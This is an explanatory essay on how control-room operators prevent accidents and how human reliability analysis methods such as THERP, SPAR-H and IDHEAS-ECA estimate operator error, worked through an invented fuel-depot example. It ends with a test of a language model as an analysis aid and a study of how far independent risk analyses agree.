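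In their account, a good operator works between the design of the whole system and the details of a single fault. The operator recognises patterns across the system and keeps a stock of scenarios for what to do if a particular thing happens. A controller on the invented pipeline might know the pattern that line pressure usually rises on Friday evenings, when several depots fill up together. Tonight one depot also has a gauge that sticks, and the controller already has a scenario for where its petrol could go if it closed early. The controller needs to know about the gauge to notice quickly what is different tonight, and needs to know the pattern to see why the fault matters to the other depots.

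Roe and Schulman describe four modes in which operators work. The mode depends on volatility, meaning how much unpredictable or uncontrollable conditions threaten the service, and on how many options the operators have left.

| Mode | Volatility | Options | What operators do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Low | Many | Keep reserves and explore alternatives before they need them | Complacency |
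| Just-in-time | High | Many | Put together a response from whatever is available at that moment | Misjudgement under pressure |
| Just-for-now | High | Few | Use quick fixes while trying to regain options | The fix stays in place and makes things worse |
| Just-this-way | High, until operators force it down | Almost none | Impose one emergency instruction on everybody | Somebody does not comply |

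When all three depots on the pipeline have plenty of room, the controller works "just in case". If depots start closing valves without warning, the controller redirects the petrol "just in time". If only one depot has any room, the controller may ask it to take a little more than planned, "just for now". When that room runs out, the controller stops the pumps and tells everyone.

The best-known evidence comes from California. The state had broken up its electricity companies and created the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) to run the grid. In the crisis of 2000–01, generating companies held back power to raise the price. Boin and van Eeten quote an account of days when CAISO forecast demand of 42,000 megawatts but had only 32,000 scheduled that morning. The operators had to find the rest through a real-time market intended for about the last one per cent.

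They did so by bringing analysts into the control room and using planning models for live advice. They also made illegal, off-the-record calls to generating companies to tell them how close the grid was to collapse. De Bruijne and van Eeten (2007), in *Systems that Should Have Failed*, which draws on more than 130 interviews across several industries, count 125 days on which reserves fell to 1.5 per cent. Rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for 27 hours in total. That was within the normal range for the old companies, although more lines were overloaded and the grid ran closer to failure.

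The operators themselves often attributed their success to luck. One shift manager told the researchers that a well-timed voltage change had been a "sheer stroke of luck". Boin and van Eeten warn that people tend to infer resilience from survival, and they compare CAISO with NASA, which had many of the same features but lost two space shuttles. The four modes convincingly describe what operators do, but the California record is much weaker evidence that using them kept the power on.

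Writers on control rooms also disagree about experimenting. De Bruijne and van Eeten list increased real-time experimentation among the things that helped. STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think* says that operators improvise within their comfort zone but resist trial and error on the live system. Both could be right if the experiments were small and easy to undo. For example, a dispatcher can reverse most instructions within minutes, but cannot overload the grid to find out how much it will bear.

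CAISO's operators ran out of options during a heatwave in August 2020. On the Saturday, according to Greentech Media's *How California Has Escaped More Rolling Blackouts This Week*, they had already lost about 1,000 megawatts of wind power when a generator quickly cut its output by 400 megawatts at around 6:15 in the evening. Ten minutes later CAISO ordered utilities to disconnect 470 megawatts of demand, and lifted the order after about half an hour. The operators were in the just-this-way mode, deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the grid. California State Assembly's *Summer Readiness* (2021) puts the number affected at 321,000 that day and 492,000 the day before, in the first such outages for nearly 20 years.

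### How often people prevent accidents

Cases like California can't show how common such rescues are. The most ambitious attempt to estimate this comes from aviation, and was prompted by NASA researchers' worry about the familiar statistic that human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. People use this figure to argue for removing pilots from the cockpit. Holbrook and colleagues object that it comes entirely from flights that went wrong. Anyone deciding whether to remove pilots also needs to know what they do on the other flights.

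*Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, 2019) makes a rough comparison between how often pilots manage malfunctions and how often human error contributes to accidents. Between 2007 and 2016, commercial jets made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of these, that is about 310 accidents. A working group of the American regulator and the industry had reported that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights, which would be nearly 49 million flights. On these figures, pilots managed a malfunction about 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

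That ratio is often mistaken for a count of accidents prevented. Most malfunctions would not bring down an aircraft even if the crew ignored them. If one in a thousand would have ended in an accident, pilots prevented about 49,000 accidents, far more than the 310, but if it was one in a million, they prevented only about 49. The comparison depends on this share, which nobody has measured. The calculation also assumes that the flights behind the 20 per cent figure were typical of airlines everywhere. But it leaves out the bad weather, conflicting traffic and controllers' mistakes that pilots also deal with.

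ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article on NASA's research in the magazine of the American pilots' union, claims more broadly that pilots "consistently save the day". The union has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but older evidence comes from people with no such interest. Ale and Slater recount that in the 1960s Alan Swain and his colleagues found that human actions led to failures much less often than psychologists' error rates predicted. Something was catching the errors before they did harm, though it may not always have been a person.

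So operators very probably prevent many more accidents than the records show, but nobody knows yet how many. We also can't tell from the figures how a more automated aircraft would have handled the same malfunctions.

### The dispute over Safety-II

Safety-II rests on Hollnagel's idea that things usually go right because people keep adjusting their work to the conditions, and that the same adjustments sometimes lead to accidents. He concludes that companies should study ordinary successful work as well as failures, and try to make more work succeed. Holbrook and colleagues go further and write that following rules and procedures is not why things go well. This seems overstated, since flight crews work through checklists all day, and many of the items are there because an earlier crew forgot them.

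Ale and Slater report Leveson's objection that supporters of Safety-II never define "going right". Ale and Slater think this does practical damage, because a near miss ends without harm and a company can therefore record it as a success and change nothing. They also observe that Safety-II's examples mostly involve workers who know enough to judge the effects of what they do. In a large plant, often nobody knows enough to do this; the depot operator who closes a valve, for example, can't see the other tanks.

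The two sides are closer than they sound. Ale and Slater acknowledge that Safety-II's supporters hope someone will notice a useful adaptation and write it into the procedures. Hollnagel accepts that managers have to rein in variation when it threatens to get out of control. They disagree about how anyone would recognise that point before an accident. Ale and Slater treat broken rules as the sign, but they also say that some rules are impossible to follow, so a broken rule alone isn't enough to show that variation is getting out of control.

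#### Fukushima Daini, 2011

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear station also struck Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor station about 12 kilometres to the south. Flooding disabled the systems that removed heat from three of the reactors. The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent for new motors and cable, and about 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day to power the pumps. When pressure began to rise fastest in a reactor other than the one they were working on, Masuda changed the order of the work. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

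Hollnagel's view fits the Daini case well. The workers had no ready-made plan for such a job, and following the existing procedures would not have been enough. The outcome also clearly counts as "going right", because the reactors stayed intact. But the workers at Daini still had one outside power line and readings from their instruments. Workers at Daiichi also improvised, with car batteries and fire engines, but they had lost almost all their power, and three reactors melted down. Improvisation saved the reactors at Daini only because some equipment had survived. A company that treated the episode only as a success might never ask why one flood could disable the cooling of three reactors.

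#### The windscreen, 1990

On 10 June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet as it climbed to cruising height. The rush of air pulled the captain halfway out of the aircraft. Cabin crew held on to him while the co-pilot landed at Southampton, and everyone survived.

Ale and Slater tell this as the story of a mechanic who dropped the bolts and fetched slightly thinner ones, but the official investigators gave a different and more instructive account. A shift maintenance manager on a short-staffed night shift decided to replace the old bolts because some were damaged. The storekeeper said which size the job required, but the old bolts, which were shorter than specified, had held for four years, so the manager tried to match those instead. The manager compared the bolts by eye and picked 84, of the 90 needed, that were too thin.

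This case supports the critics. Because one wrong bolt had caused no trouble for four years, it became the standard for choosing the next. Ale and Slater add, with some sarcasm, that Safety-II could count the landing as a success. Hollnagel would be unlikely to accept that reading, but the flight is still a problem for his theory, because "performance variability" describes both the manager's adjustment to the conditions and the co-pilot's.

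One difference between them is how soon each could see the result. The co-pilot knew within seconds whether the aircraft was responding, and Masuda's teams had pressure readings to guide them. The manager could not find out that the bolts were too thin until the aircraft was high enough for the cabin pressure to push the windscreen out. Organisations can safely give people more freedom to adapt where they quickly see the effects of their actions and can still reverse them. The investigators also found that the airline's audits had missed this manager's working habits because nobody directly monitored how shift managers worked.

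### Changing the rule or stopping the deviation

Ale and Slater want a company to ask, at each deviation, why it was convenient or necessary. If the new way is easier and no more dangerous, it belongs in the rules. If nobody can do the work without breaking the rules, the company has to revise the rules or give up the work. They warn that tolerating unworkable rules is contagious, because people soon start to ignore the essential ones too. With the lessons of the two cases added, this becomes a procedure that a depot could use:

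1. Find out from the people who do the work what they do, how often and why. Ask on more than one shift, and don't threaten anyone with punishment.
2. Work out what the rule is for, and which safeguards or other sites depend on it. If nobody remembers, keep the rule until someone has found out.
3. If the deviation disables a safeguard, or its effects would show only when it is too late to correct them, stop it at once and study it afterwards.
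4. Check whether people can follow the rule with the staff, time and equipment they really have. If they can't, change the rule or the job, and suspend the work if neither can be made safe.
5. If they can follow it, compare both ways of working under bad conditions as well as normal ones. Adopt the deviation if it is no more dangerous, after the same formal review as any other change to the plant. Otherwise enforce the rule and remove whatever made people want to break it.
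6. Go back some weeks later and watch what people do now.

California's grid operators give an example of a deviation worth adopting. In 2004 CAISO introduced software that chose which power plants should run, and some of its choices were plainly wrong. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes how operators got round these errors by deliberately skewing the demand forecasts they fed into the software. Engineers then used these workarounds to tune it. If managers had forbidden the practice, the engineers would have lost their best information about the fault.

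Suppose operators at the invented depot have started to telephone the pipeline control room ten minutes before they close the valve. This call isn't in the procedure, but it gives the other depots some warning, so it should be added, with a note that nobody should delay closing the valve in an alarm to make the call. The habit of waiting for the high-level alarm before closing the valve has to stop immediately, because it uses up a safeguard every time a tank is filled.

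Handing over the shift while the tank fills is harder to judge. A ban would not work if some fillings last longer than a shift. The depot could instead forbid handovers when the tank has less than an hour's room left, which is 300 cubic metres at 300 cubic metres an hour. If one other depot closes its valve, that room fills in 40 minutes, which is enough for even a slow handover. If both close, all 900 cubic metres an hour come to this tank and the room fills in 20 minutes, so the rule also has to require one person to stay at the screen.

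## Putting operator actions into a risk model

The depot could tighten its handover rule, add the telephone call to its procedure, or stop operators from waiting for the alarm. Each change takes staff time or money. Watching the work shows why each would help, but not by how much. To estimate that, a company needs an integrated risk model, which combines equipment failure, human action and management influences in one quantitative model.

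These models grew out of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed for nuclear power stations. According to *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, a paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such an assessment addresses three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The NRC published a two-volume manual for the technique, the *PRA Procedures Guide*, in 1983, and analysts still build their models from the same main parts.

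### From a stuck gauge to an overfill

An initiating event is the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. For the invented tank, it is the gauge sticking while the tank fills. If the depot fills the tank 200 times a year and the gauge sticks once in 1,000 fillings, the initiating event happens 0.2 times a year on average, or once every five years. All the figures for the tank are illustrative.

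An event tree then branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. The tree below assumes the depot has given the high-level alarm its own sensor, so it still sounds when the gauge sticks. The operator's response fails 1 time in 10, and the trip fails 1 time in 100.

| Operator | Trip | Calculation | Times a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the flow | Not needed | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 | No spill |
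| Fails | Works | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0198 | No spill |
| Fails | Fails | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0002 | Overfill |

That is one overfill in 5,000 years for this tank, or one every ten years among 500 tanks like it. The 0.2 is a frequency, and the other figures are probabilities that each assume the earlier failures have happened. The 0.01 must therefore be the chance that the trip fails on a night when the operator has already failed, which may be higher than on an ordinary night.

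A depot can check the middle row, which predicts that the trip will have to prevent an overfill about once in 50 years. If the trip has already done this twice in five years, the gauge or the operator is performing much worse than the model assumes. If the gauge stuck as often as the one at Buncefield, at a rate of about 56 times a year, and nobody freed it, the same tree would predict an overfill about every 18 years.

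Each tree covers one initiating event. The tank can also overflow because someone enters the wrong planned level, or because another depot closes its valve and the flow suddenly rises. The analyst draws a tree for each event and adds up the overfills. The total leaves out any event the analyst hasn't identified, so the model is only as complete as the hazard analysis behind it. STPA is one method for that analysis.

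### Fault trees, and the people in them

An event tree needs a probability for each safeguard, and a fault tree supplies it. The analyst writes the failure at the top, here "the trip does not stop the flow", and works down through the causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

Suppose the trip has its own shut-off valve. It fails if the sensor is dead (0.002), the relay fails (0.001), the valve sticks open (0.005), or a technician has left the switch disabled after a test (0.002). These causes meet at an OR gate, and because the probabilities are small, the analyst can add them to get 0.01. If the depot buys a second sensor and either sensor can trigger the trip, both must fail, so they go under an AND gate. If they fail independently, their contribution drops to 0.002 × 0.002, or four in a million. The trip's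 failure probability falls only from 0.01 to about 0.008, because most of what remains comes from the valve.

The technician in that tree acted weeks before the gauge stuck. Analysts look for human actions that precede the initiating event, cause it, or respond to it. The failure to fit the padlock on the switch at Buncefield is an example of the first kind, and entering the wrong level is an example of the second. A model that includes only responses leaves out much of what people do to the equipment.

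Models also tend to cover only one kind of mistake. Alan Swain distinguished errors of omission (failing to do something required) from errors of commission (doing something wrong or unnecessary). *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still uses that distinction. The tank's event tree includes only an omission, leaving the valve open. It has no branch for an operator who believes the gauge and overrides the trip, which would defeat two safeguards with one decision.

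### THERP and the tank operator

Test records can provide the trip's figures, but few depots have records of operators ignoring alarms. Human reliability analysis is a group of methods for estimating a human error probability, which is the share of opportunities on which a person fails at a defined task.

Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known early method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The handbook is also meant to help readers recognise equipment, procedures and policies that make errors likely, so it has some use even for people who distrust its numbers. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the analysis in detail. The analyst breaks the task into steps, looks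 up an error probability for each in the handbook's tables, adjusts it for the conditions, allows for errors that someone will catch, and combines the results.

On the tank, suppose the trip operates when 60 cubic metres have arrived since the alarm. At 300 cubic metres an hour, the operator has 12 minutes. The valve takes two minutes to close, which leaves ten to work out what is happening. THERP's tables then give roughly these figures:

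- **Noticing the alarm:** 0.0001 if it is the only one. When more than 40 alarms sound close together, the figure for each rises to 0.25.
- **Diagnosis:** 0.1 if the crew has ten minutes, 0.01 with twenty and 0.001 with thirty. The tank operator needs some of that time because the alarm and the gauge contradict each other.
- **Choosing the right valve control:** 0.003 for picking the wrong one from a group that look alike and differ only in their labels.

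The operator has to get all three right, and the chance of that is 0.9999 × 0.9 × 0.997, or 0.897. The response therefore fails with a probability of about 0.103, close to the 0.1 in the event tree. Nearly all of that comes from errors in diagnosis, so more practice at finding the valve would hardly change the result. Lowering the alarm point by 50 cubic metres would give the operator ten more minutes and cut the failure probability to about 0.013. Overfills would fall almost eightfold, but some storage space would be lost.

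The diagnosis figures came from expert judgement about nuclear control-room crews, but a lone operator at a fuel depot at four in the morning could well take longer to make a diagnosis.

### SPAR-H, with poor displays and high stress

THERP is slow to apply, and the NRC wanted a quicker method for its own plant models. David Gertman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory published the manual for SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk – Human Reliability Analysis) in 2005. SPAR-H divides every task into diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, with a nominal error probability of 0.001. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (displays and controls), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier that is applied to the nominal probability.

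| Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action |
|---|---|---|
| Poor displays and controls | 10 | 10 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Low experience or training | 10 | 3 |
| Poor work processes | 2 | 5 |
| Good displays and controls | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under nominal conditions, the tank operator's probability of failure is 0.011, the sum of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Poor displays and high stress together multiply both probabilities by 20, to 0.2 and 0.02, which raises the total to 0.22.

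If the operator is also poorly trained, the multiplier for diagnosis is 10 × 2 × 10, or 200, and the "probability" comes out at 2. SPAR-H has a correction for this, which analysts apply when three or more factors are worse than nominal. With N as the nominal probability and C as the combined multiplier, the formula is:

error probability = N × C ÷ (N × (C − 1) + 1)

The probability of failure is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 0.67, for diagnosis and 0.057 for action, where the multiplier is 60. Adding the two shows that the operator now fails about 73 times in 100.

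The SPAR-H multipliers are less precise than they look. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* reports that the method's documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and that most of them trace back to THERP. Similar results from the two methods therefore only weakly confirm each other.

### The standard credit of 0.1

Chemical companies and fuel depots often skip this work and use layer-of-protection analysis instead. The analyst gives each independent safeguard a round failure probability, usually a power of ten, and multiplies these as in the tank's event tree. The usual figure for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1. To use it, the company should be able to show that the signal is clear and independent of the initiating fault, that the response is simple and written down, that operators practise it, and that they have enough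 time, often at least ten minutes.

| Estimate for the operator | Chance of failure | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, all factors nominal | 0.011 | 0.000022 |
| Layer-of-protection credit | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| THERP, ten minutes for diagnosis | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| SPAR-H, poor displays and high stress | 0.22 | 0.00044 |
| SPAR-H, with low training as well | 0.73 | 0.0015 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 66, even though the gauge, alarm and trip are the same. The standard credit is cautious for a well-equipped control room but too generous for a depot with poor displays. A safeguard normally has to stop at least nine in ten sequences to count as a layer, so an analyst who accepts the figure of 0.22 should give this operator no credit until the displays improve.

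The time condition also depends on the rest of the pipeline. If one of the other two depots closes its valve, this tank fills at 450 cubic metres an hour, and the 60 cubic metres fill in eight minutes. If both close their valves, the time falls to four minutes. The depot may therefore meet the ten-minute condition when all three valves are open but fail it whenever another depot closes its valve.

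### What IDHEAS changed

By the 2010s, NRC analysts had to assess work that the older methods hardly covered, such as connecting portable pumps after a flood or operating a plant while its reactor is shut down. The commissioners had also asked for a single method, or at least guidance on when to use each one. The staff responded with a general methodology and then a working version, which NRC published in 2022 as *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

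In place of SPAR-H's division into diagnosis and action, IDHEAS-ECA has five functions. On the tank, they are:

- **Detection:** noticing the alarm.
- **Understanding:** realising that the gauge, and not the alarm, is wrong.
- **Decision-making:** choosing to stop the flow at once.
- **Action execution:** closing the right valve.
- **Interteam coordination:** telling the pipeline control room.

The analyst estimates how likely each failure is, assuming the earlier functions succeeded, and includes only critical tasks, which are those the action cannot succeed without. The telephone call is not critical for this tank, which is safe without it, but it may be critical for the tank at the third depot.

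Twenty factors describe the conditions. Three of them set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The tank operator does badly on information, because two instruments disagree. The other 17 have weights, which NRC derived from studies and operating data by dividing the error rate under a bad condition by the rate without it. The analyst adds the weights instead of multiplying them:

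error probability = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …) ÷ recovery factor

SPAR-H gives poor displays a weight of 10 and stress a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights makes an error 20 times as likely, while adding them with this formula makes it 1 + 9 + 1, or 11, times as likely. With a base probability of 0.01, the choice of formula almost halves the estimate, from 0.2 to 0.11, even if analysts agree about the depot.

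SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA also treat good conditions differently. In SPAR-H, good displays halve the error probability. In IDHEAS-ECA, good conditions can only cancel bad ones, and the error probability has a minimum, which represents the best that a crew with checking and supervision can achieve.

The recovery factor accounts for errors that people catch in time. Its default is 1, meaning no recovery, and NRC gives no standard values above 1. Before raising it, the analyst has to show that the error can be corrected, that a cue will reveal it, that someone is responsible for watching for the cue, and that enough time remains. If the tank operator closes the wrong valve, the stuck gauge gives no cue that petrol is still flowing, so the factor should stay at 1.

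The largest change for the tank is a separate term for time. Even a crew that makes no mistakes can finish too late. The analyst estimates how long the action takes, how long the crew has, and how much both vary, and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. The two parts then combine:

total = 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of running out of time)

Suppose the response time is normally distributed with a mean of six minutes and a standard deviation of two minutes, and the chance of error is 0.1.

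| Open depots | Time available | Chance of running out of time | Operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 minutes | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Two | 8 minutes | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Only this one | 4 minutes | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The operator is the same in each of these rows. Decisions at other depots change the safeguard from fairly good to nearly useless, and an analyst who used one fixed probability for the alarm response would miss this.

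### Dependence between human actions

Suppose the depot adds a supervisor who should also see the alarm and close the valve if the operator does not. Each of them fails 1 time in 10. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 100, and overfills would drop tenfold. But they use the same screens, so whatever misleads the operator may also mislead the supervisor.

THERP has five levels of dependence between the operator's failure and the supervisor's. Each level has a formula that converts k, the supervisor's ordinary chance of failure, into the supervisor's chance of failure once the operator has already failed.

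| Dependence | Formula | Supervisor fails after operator | Overfills a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.000029 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.000046 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.00011 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The supervisor reduces the probability of failure tenfold in the top row of the table but does not reduce it at all in the bottom row. The formulas also limit how much a better supervisor can help. Even at low dependence, a supervisor who never made an independent error would still fail 1 time in 20 after the operator had failed.

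SPAR-H uses the same formulas, but analysts choose the dependence level based on whether the same crew does both tasks, close together in time, in the same place, and without any new cue. A supervisor who checks the same screens a minute later meets all four conditions, which indicates strong dependence. In the NRC's IDHEAS method, analysts instead assess how the first failure changes the context of the next action. For example, the crew may have less time or may now believe the wrong explanation.

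The size of each step in the table has never had much evidence behind it. NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook has a section on alternative methods for setting the intermediate levels. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the final values had no documented basis, that the handbook recommended revising them, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

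They treat dependence as a percentage of the distance from k to certain failure. On this scale, THERP's low, moderate and high levels are 5, 14.3 and 50 per cent. They estimated dependence from the errors student operators made while raising the power of a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level.

Each of these estimates rests on only one or two students who failed both actions, and one of the 100 per cent figures comes from a single student. Yang and Park also took k from SPAR-H, as 0.001, because they assumed that dependence had already affected the error rates in their data, where students failed some actions a quarter or a third of the time. In one pair, 53 per cent of those who failed the earlier action also failed the later one, and Yang and Park treat almost all of this as dependence. But a third of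 all the students failed that later action, and using a third as k lowers the estimate to 30 per cent. The true value probably lies between the two estimates, since the observed failure rate includes some dependence.

There is a case for using these formulas sparingly. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* assumes that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often, and offers guidance against overusing it. This is reasonable for a reactor accident that unfolds over many hours, with new alarms and a fresh shift, but much less reasonable for two people at one screen with 12 minutes between them.

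Large risk models contain thousands of combinations of failures, and the software discards those that look too rare to matter. Three human errors with a probability of 0.01 each have a joint probability of one in a million if they are treated as independent, so the software may discard the combination before anyone checks whether the errors are dependent. Analysts therefore have to look for dependence before any combinations are discarded.

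### Adding the organisation

So far the operator's training and displays have been treated as fixed. But managers decide both, and a single decision can affect several safeguards. Dutch and Norwegian researchers built the best-known models that include the effects of such decisions.

CATS, the Causal Model for Air Transport Safety, was a project for the Dutch government led by Ben Ale, who also co-wrote the critique of Safety-II. The team began with some thirty types of accident, such as running off the runway or colliding in the air. They drew a sequence of events for each, with fault trees underneath, and added models of how pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians make errors. Then they converted everything into one Bayesian network.

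A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The pilots' model in CATS includes experience, recent training, fatigue, workload and the weather. Fatigue appears once in the network and has arrows to many errors, so a change in fatigue affects all the relevant accidents together, whereas separate fault trees would treat those errors as unrelated. The drawback is that the model has more than a thousand variables. Where the team lacked data on how strongly one variable affects another, they asked experts. Management was especially hard to quantify, and Pei-Hui Lin at Delft later worked on it by asking experts to compare influences in pairs.

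The Norwegian models deal with leaks of oil and gas on offshore platforms. Terje Aven, Snorre Sklet and Jan Erik Vinnem published BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis) in 2006. It starts from ordinary event trees and fault trees with industry-average probabilities, and adjusts them to the platform. For each basic event, the analyst picks a few influencing factors, gives each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and scores the platform on each from A (best practice) through C (industry average) to F (worst practice). The scores turn into multipliers:

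platform's probability = average probability × (weight₁ × multiplier₁ + weight₂ × multiplier₂ + …)

A score of C has a multiplier of 1. For A and F, experts set the lowest and highest probabilities they consider realistic, and the multipliers for the other letters fall in between. Suppose that, for the tank, the average operator fails 1 time in 10 and the worst realistic figure is 4 in 10, which gives F a multiplier of 4. If displays carry half the weight and score F, and everything else is average, the probability of failure is 0.1 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.25. This is close to the 0.22 that SPAR-H gave for poor displays with high stress, but the agreement means little because the weight and the worst case here are invented.

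BORA is easy to follow, and a manager can see which score changed the result. But it treats the scores as known and the factors as independent of each other. Its successor, Risk_OMT, published in 2012, drops both simplifications and concentrates on maintenance work that could cause a leak. It has two layers of factors: the layer nearest the work includes competence, time pressure and communication, and the layer above describes how well managers look after each of these. The model treats a questionnaire score as uncertain evidence about a factor, not as its true value. It also separates deliberate violations from mistakes and slips, because more training may prevent mistakes but have no effect on short cuts.

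### From a training cut to an accident frequency

A small version of such a network can show the effect of one decision about the invented tank. To save money, managers cut the alarm exercises from four a year to one. After the cut, the share of shifts on which the operator on duty is out of practice rises from 10 to 40 per cent. An operator who is in practice has a 0.08 probability of failing to stop the flow, compared with 0.28 for one who is out of practice.

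| Link in the chain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm exercises a year | 4 | 1 |
| Shifts with an operator out of practice | 10% | 40% |
| Operator fails to stop the flow | 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.16 |
| Overfills a year | 0.0002 | 0.00032 |

The cut in the training budget raises the overfill frequency by 60 per cent. If the cut also affects the technicians who test the trip, and the trip's chance of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.015, the frequency becomes 0.2 × 0.16 × 0.015, or 0.00048 a year. The cut has then more than doubled the risk, although neither safeguard looks much worse by itself.

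An analyst can also use the network to infer the likely cause of a failure. After the cut, if an operator fails to respond, the chance that this person was out of practice is 0.112 ÷ 0.16, or 70 per cent, compared with 28 per cent before. An investigator who blamed the individual would therefore usually be wrong.

The arithmetic is easier than estimating the inputs. Training records can show how many operators are out of practice, and exercises can give a rough idea of how much worse those operators perform. Hardly any depot could predict that three fewer exercises would raise the share of operators out of practice from 10 to 40 per cent, so this figure would probably be somebody's judgement. But managers have to write that judgement down to use the model, and the depot can compare it with its records a year later.

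### Digital control rooms

Many of THERP's figures apply to switches and dials on a wall panel. In a digital control room, the operator reaches a valve by opening the right window on a screen, and colleagues cannot as easily see what the operator is doing. IDHEAS-ECA covers both kinds of control room. Its factors include interface quality and whether operators can tell what the automatic systems are doing.

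There are few data on errors at screens. Yang and Park used a screen-based simulator and found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different areas of the interface. This suggests that a check may be more independent if it is on another display. However, their six candidate factors explained only a little over a third of the variation. They had to use students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator, and the students' habits may differ from those of a trained crew.

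The gap matters most for new designs. Studies of microreactors, which are very small and highly automated, still rely largely on broad categories, generic frequencies or a single simplified value for human error. Xiao and colleagues list scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. They expect that combining cognitive models with AI will improve predictions, but only with richer data and rigorous validation.

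### Language models as aids to the analysis

Much of human reliability analysis is reading procedures, writing scenarios and filling in worksheets, so it is an obvious job for a language model. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents in which a steam generator tube ruptures, one simple and one complicated, and then to analyse the operators' actions using IDHEAS-ECA. The model had no plant data and relied on its training. Two experts in the method, including J. Xing, an author of the NRC manual, reviewed the result.

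The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings, although some settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis was much weaker. The model skipped the narrative, the timeline and the task analysis, and began with a list of six human failures. It separated cooling the reactor from lowering its pressure, which analysts usually model together because operators alternate between them and each affects the other. It gave some factors a positive effect, which IDHEAS-ECA does not allow, and used terms that are not part of the method. It also named the dominant failure modes without calculating any probabilities.

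Hildebrandt and Arigi conclude that such models can help with scenarios, brainstorming and documentation, but not yet with a formal analysis. That was a fair conclusion from their test, but the model they tested dates from August 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Most of the faults came from not following the manual, which a company can give the model. Hildebrandt and Arigi propose giving the model a structured database of methods, procedures and plant systems to check its work against, or having it do single tasks under an analyst's supervision.

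Local knowledge is harder to supply. At the third depot, the figure for the alarm response depends on a shift handover that sometimes keeps operators away from the screen for 35 minutes. Neither a language model nor an analyst working from the written procedure has access to that fact unless someone has watched the handover and recorded it.

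## Judging how far a risk model can be trusted

A risk model's result does not show which facts the analyst missed, such as a slow handover at a depot. The result has two or three digits even if the analyst never visited the depot. A reviewer therefore has to test the model in other ways, such as having a second team repeat the analysis, comparing the model's predictions with what crews do, and checking its assumptions about which failures are independent and how people will react.

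### Agreement between analysts

The EU project ASSURANCE (1998–2001) tested whether seven teams analysing the same ammonia plant would reach the same answer. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and facilities for ships and trucks. The teams all had the same documents, one chance to visit the site, and answers to their questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

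Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, before and after the teams agreed on basic facts such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries.

| Accident | First round | After agreeing on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch ammonia pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| The arm that unloads ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
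| The arm that unloads trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

In the first round, one team assumed 10 metres of pipe and others up to 900, and they disagreed about whether the pipe was in use all year or for only 20 hours. Lauridsen and colleagues blame these differences on the limited involvement of the plant's staff. Any operator there could probably have answered both questions quickly.

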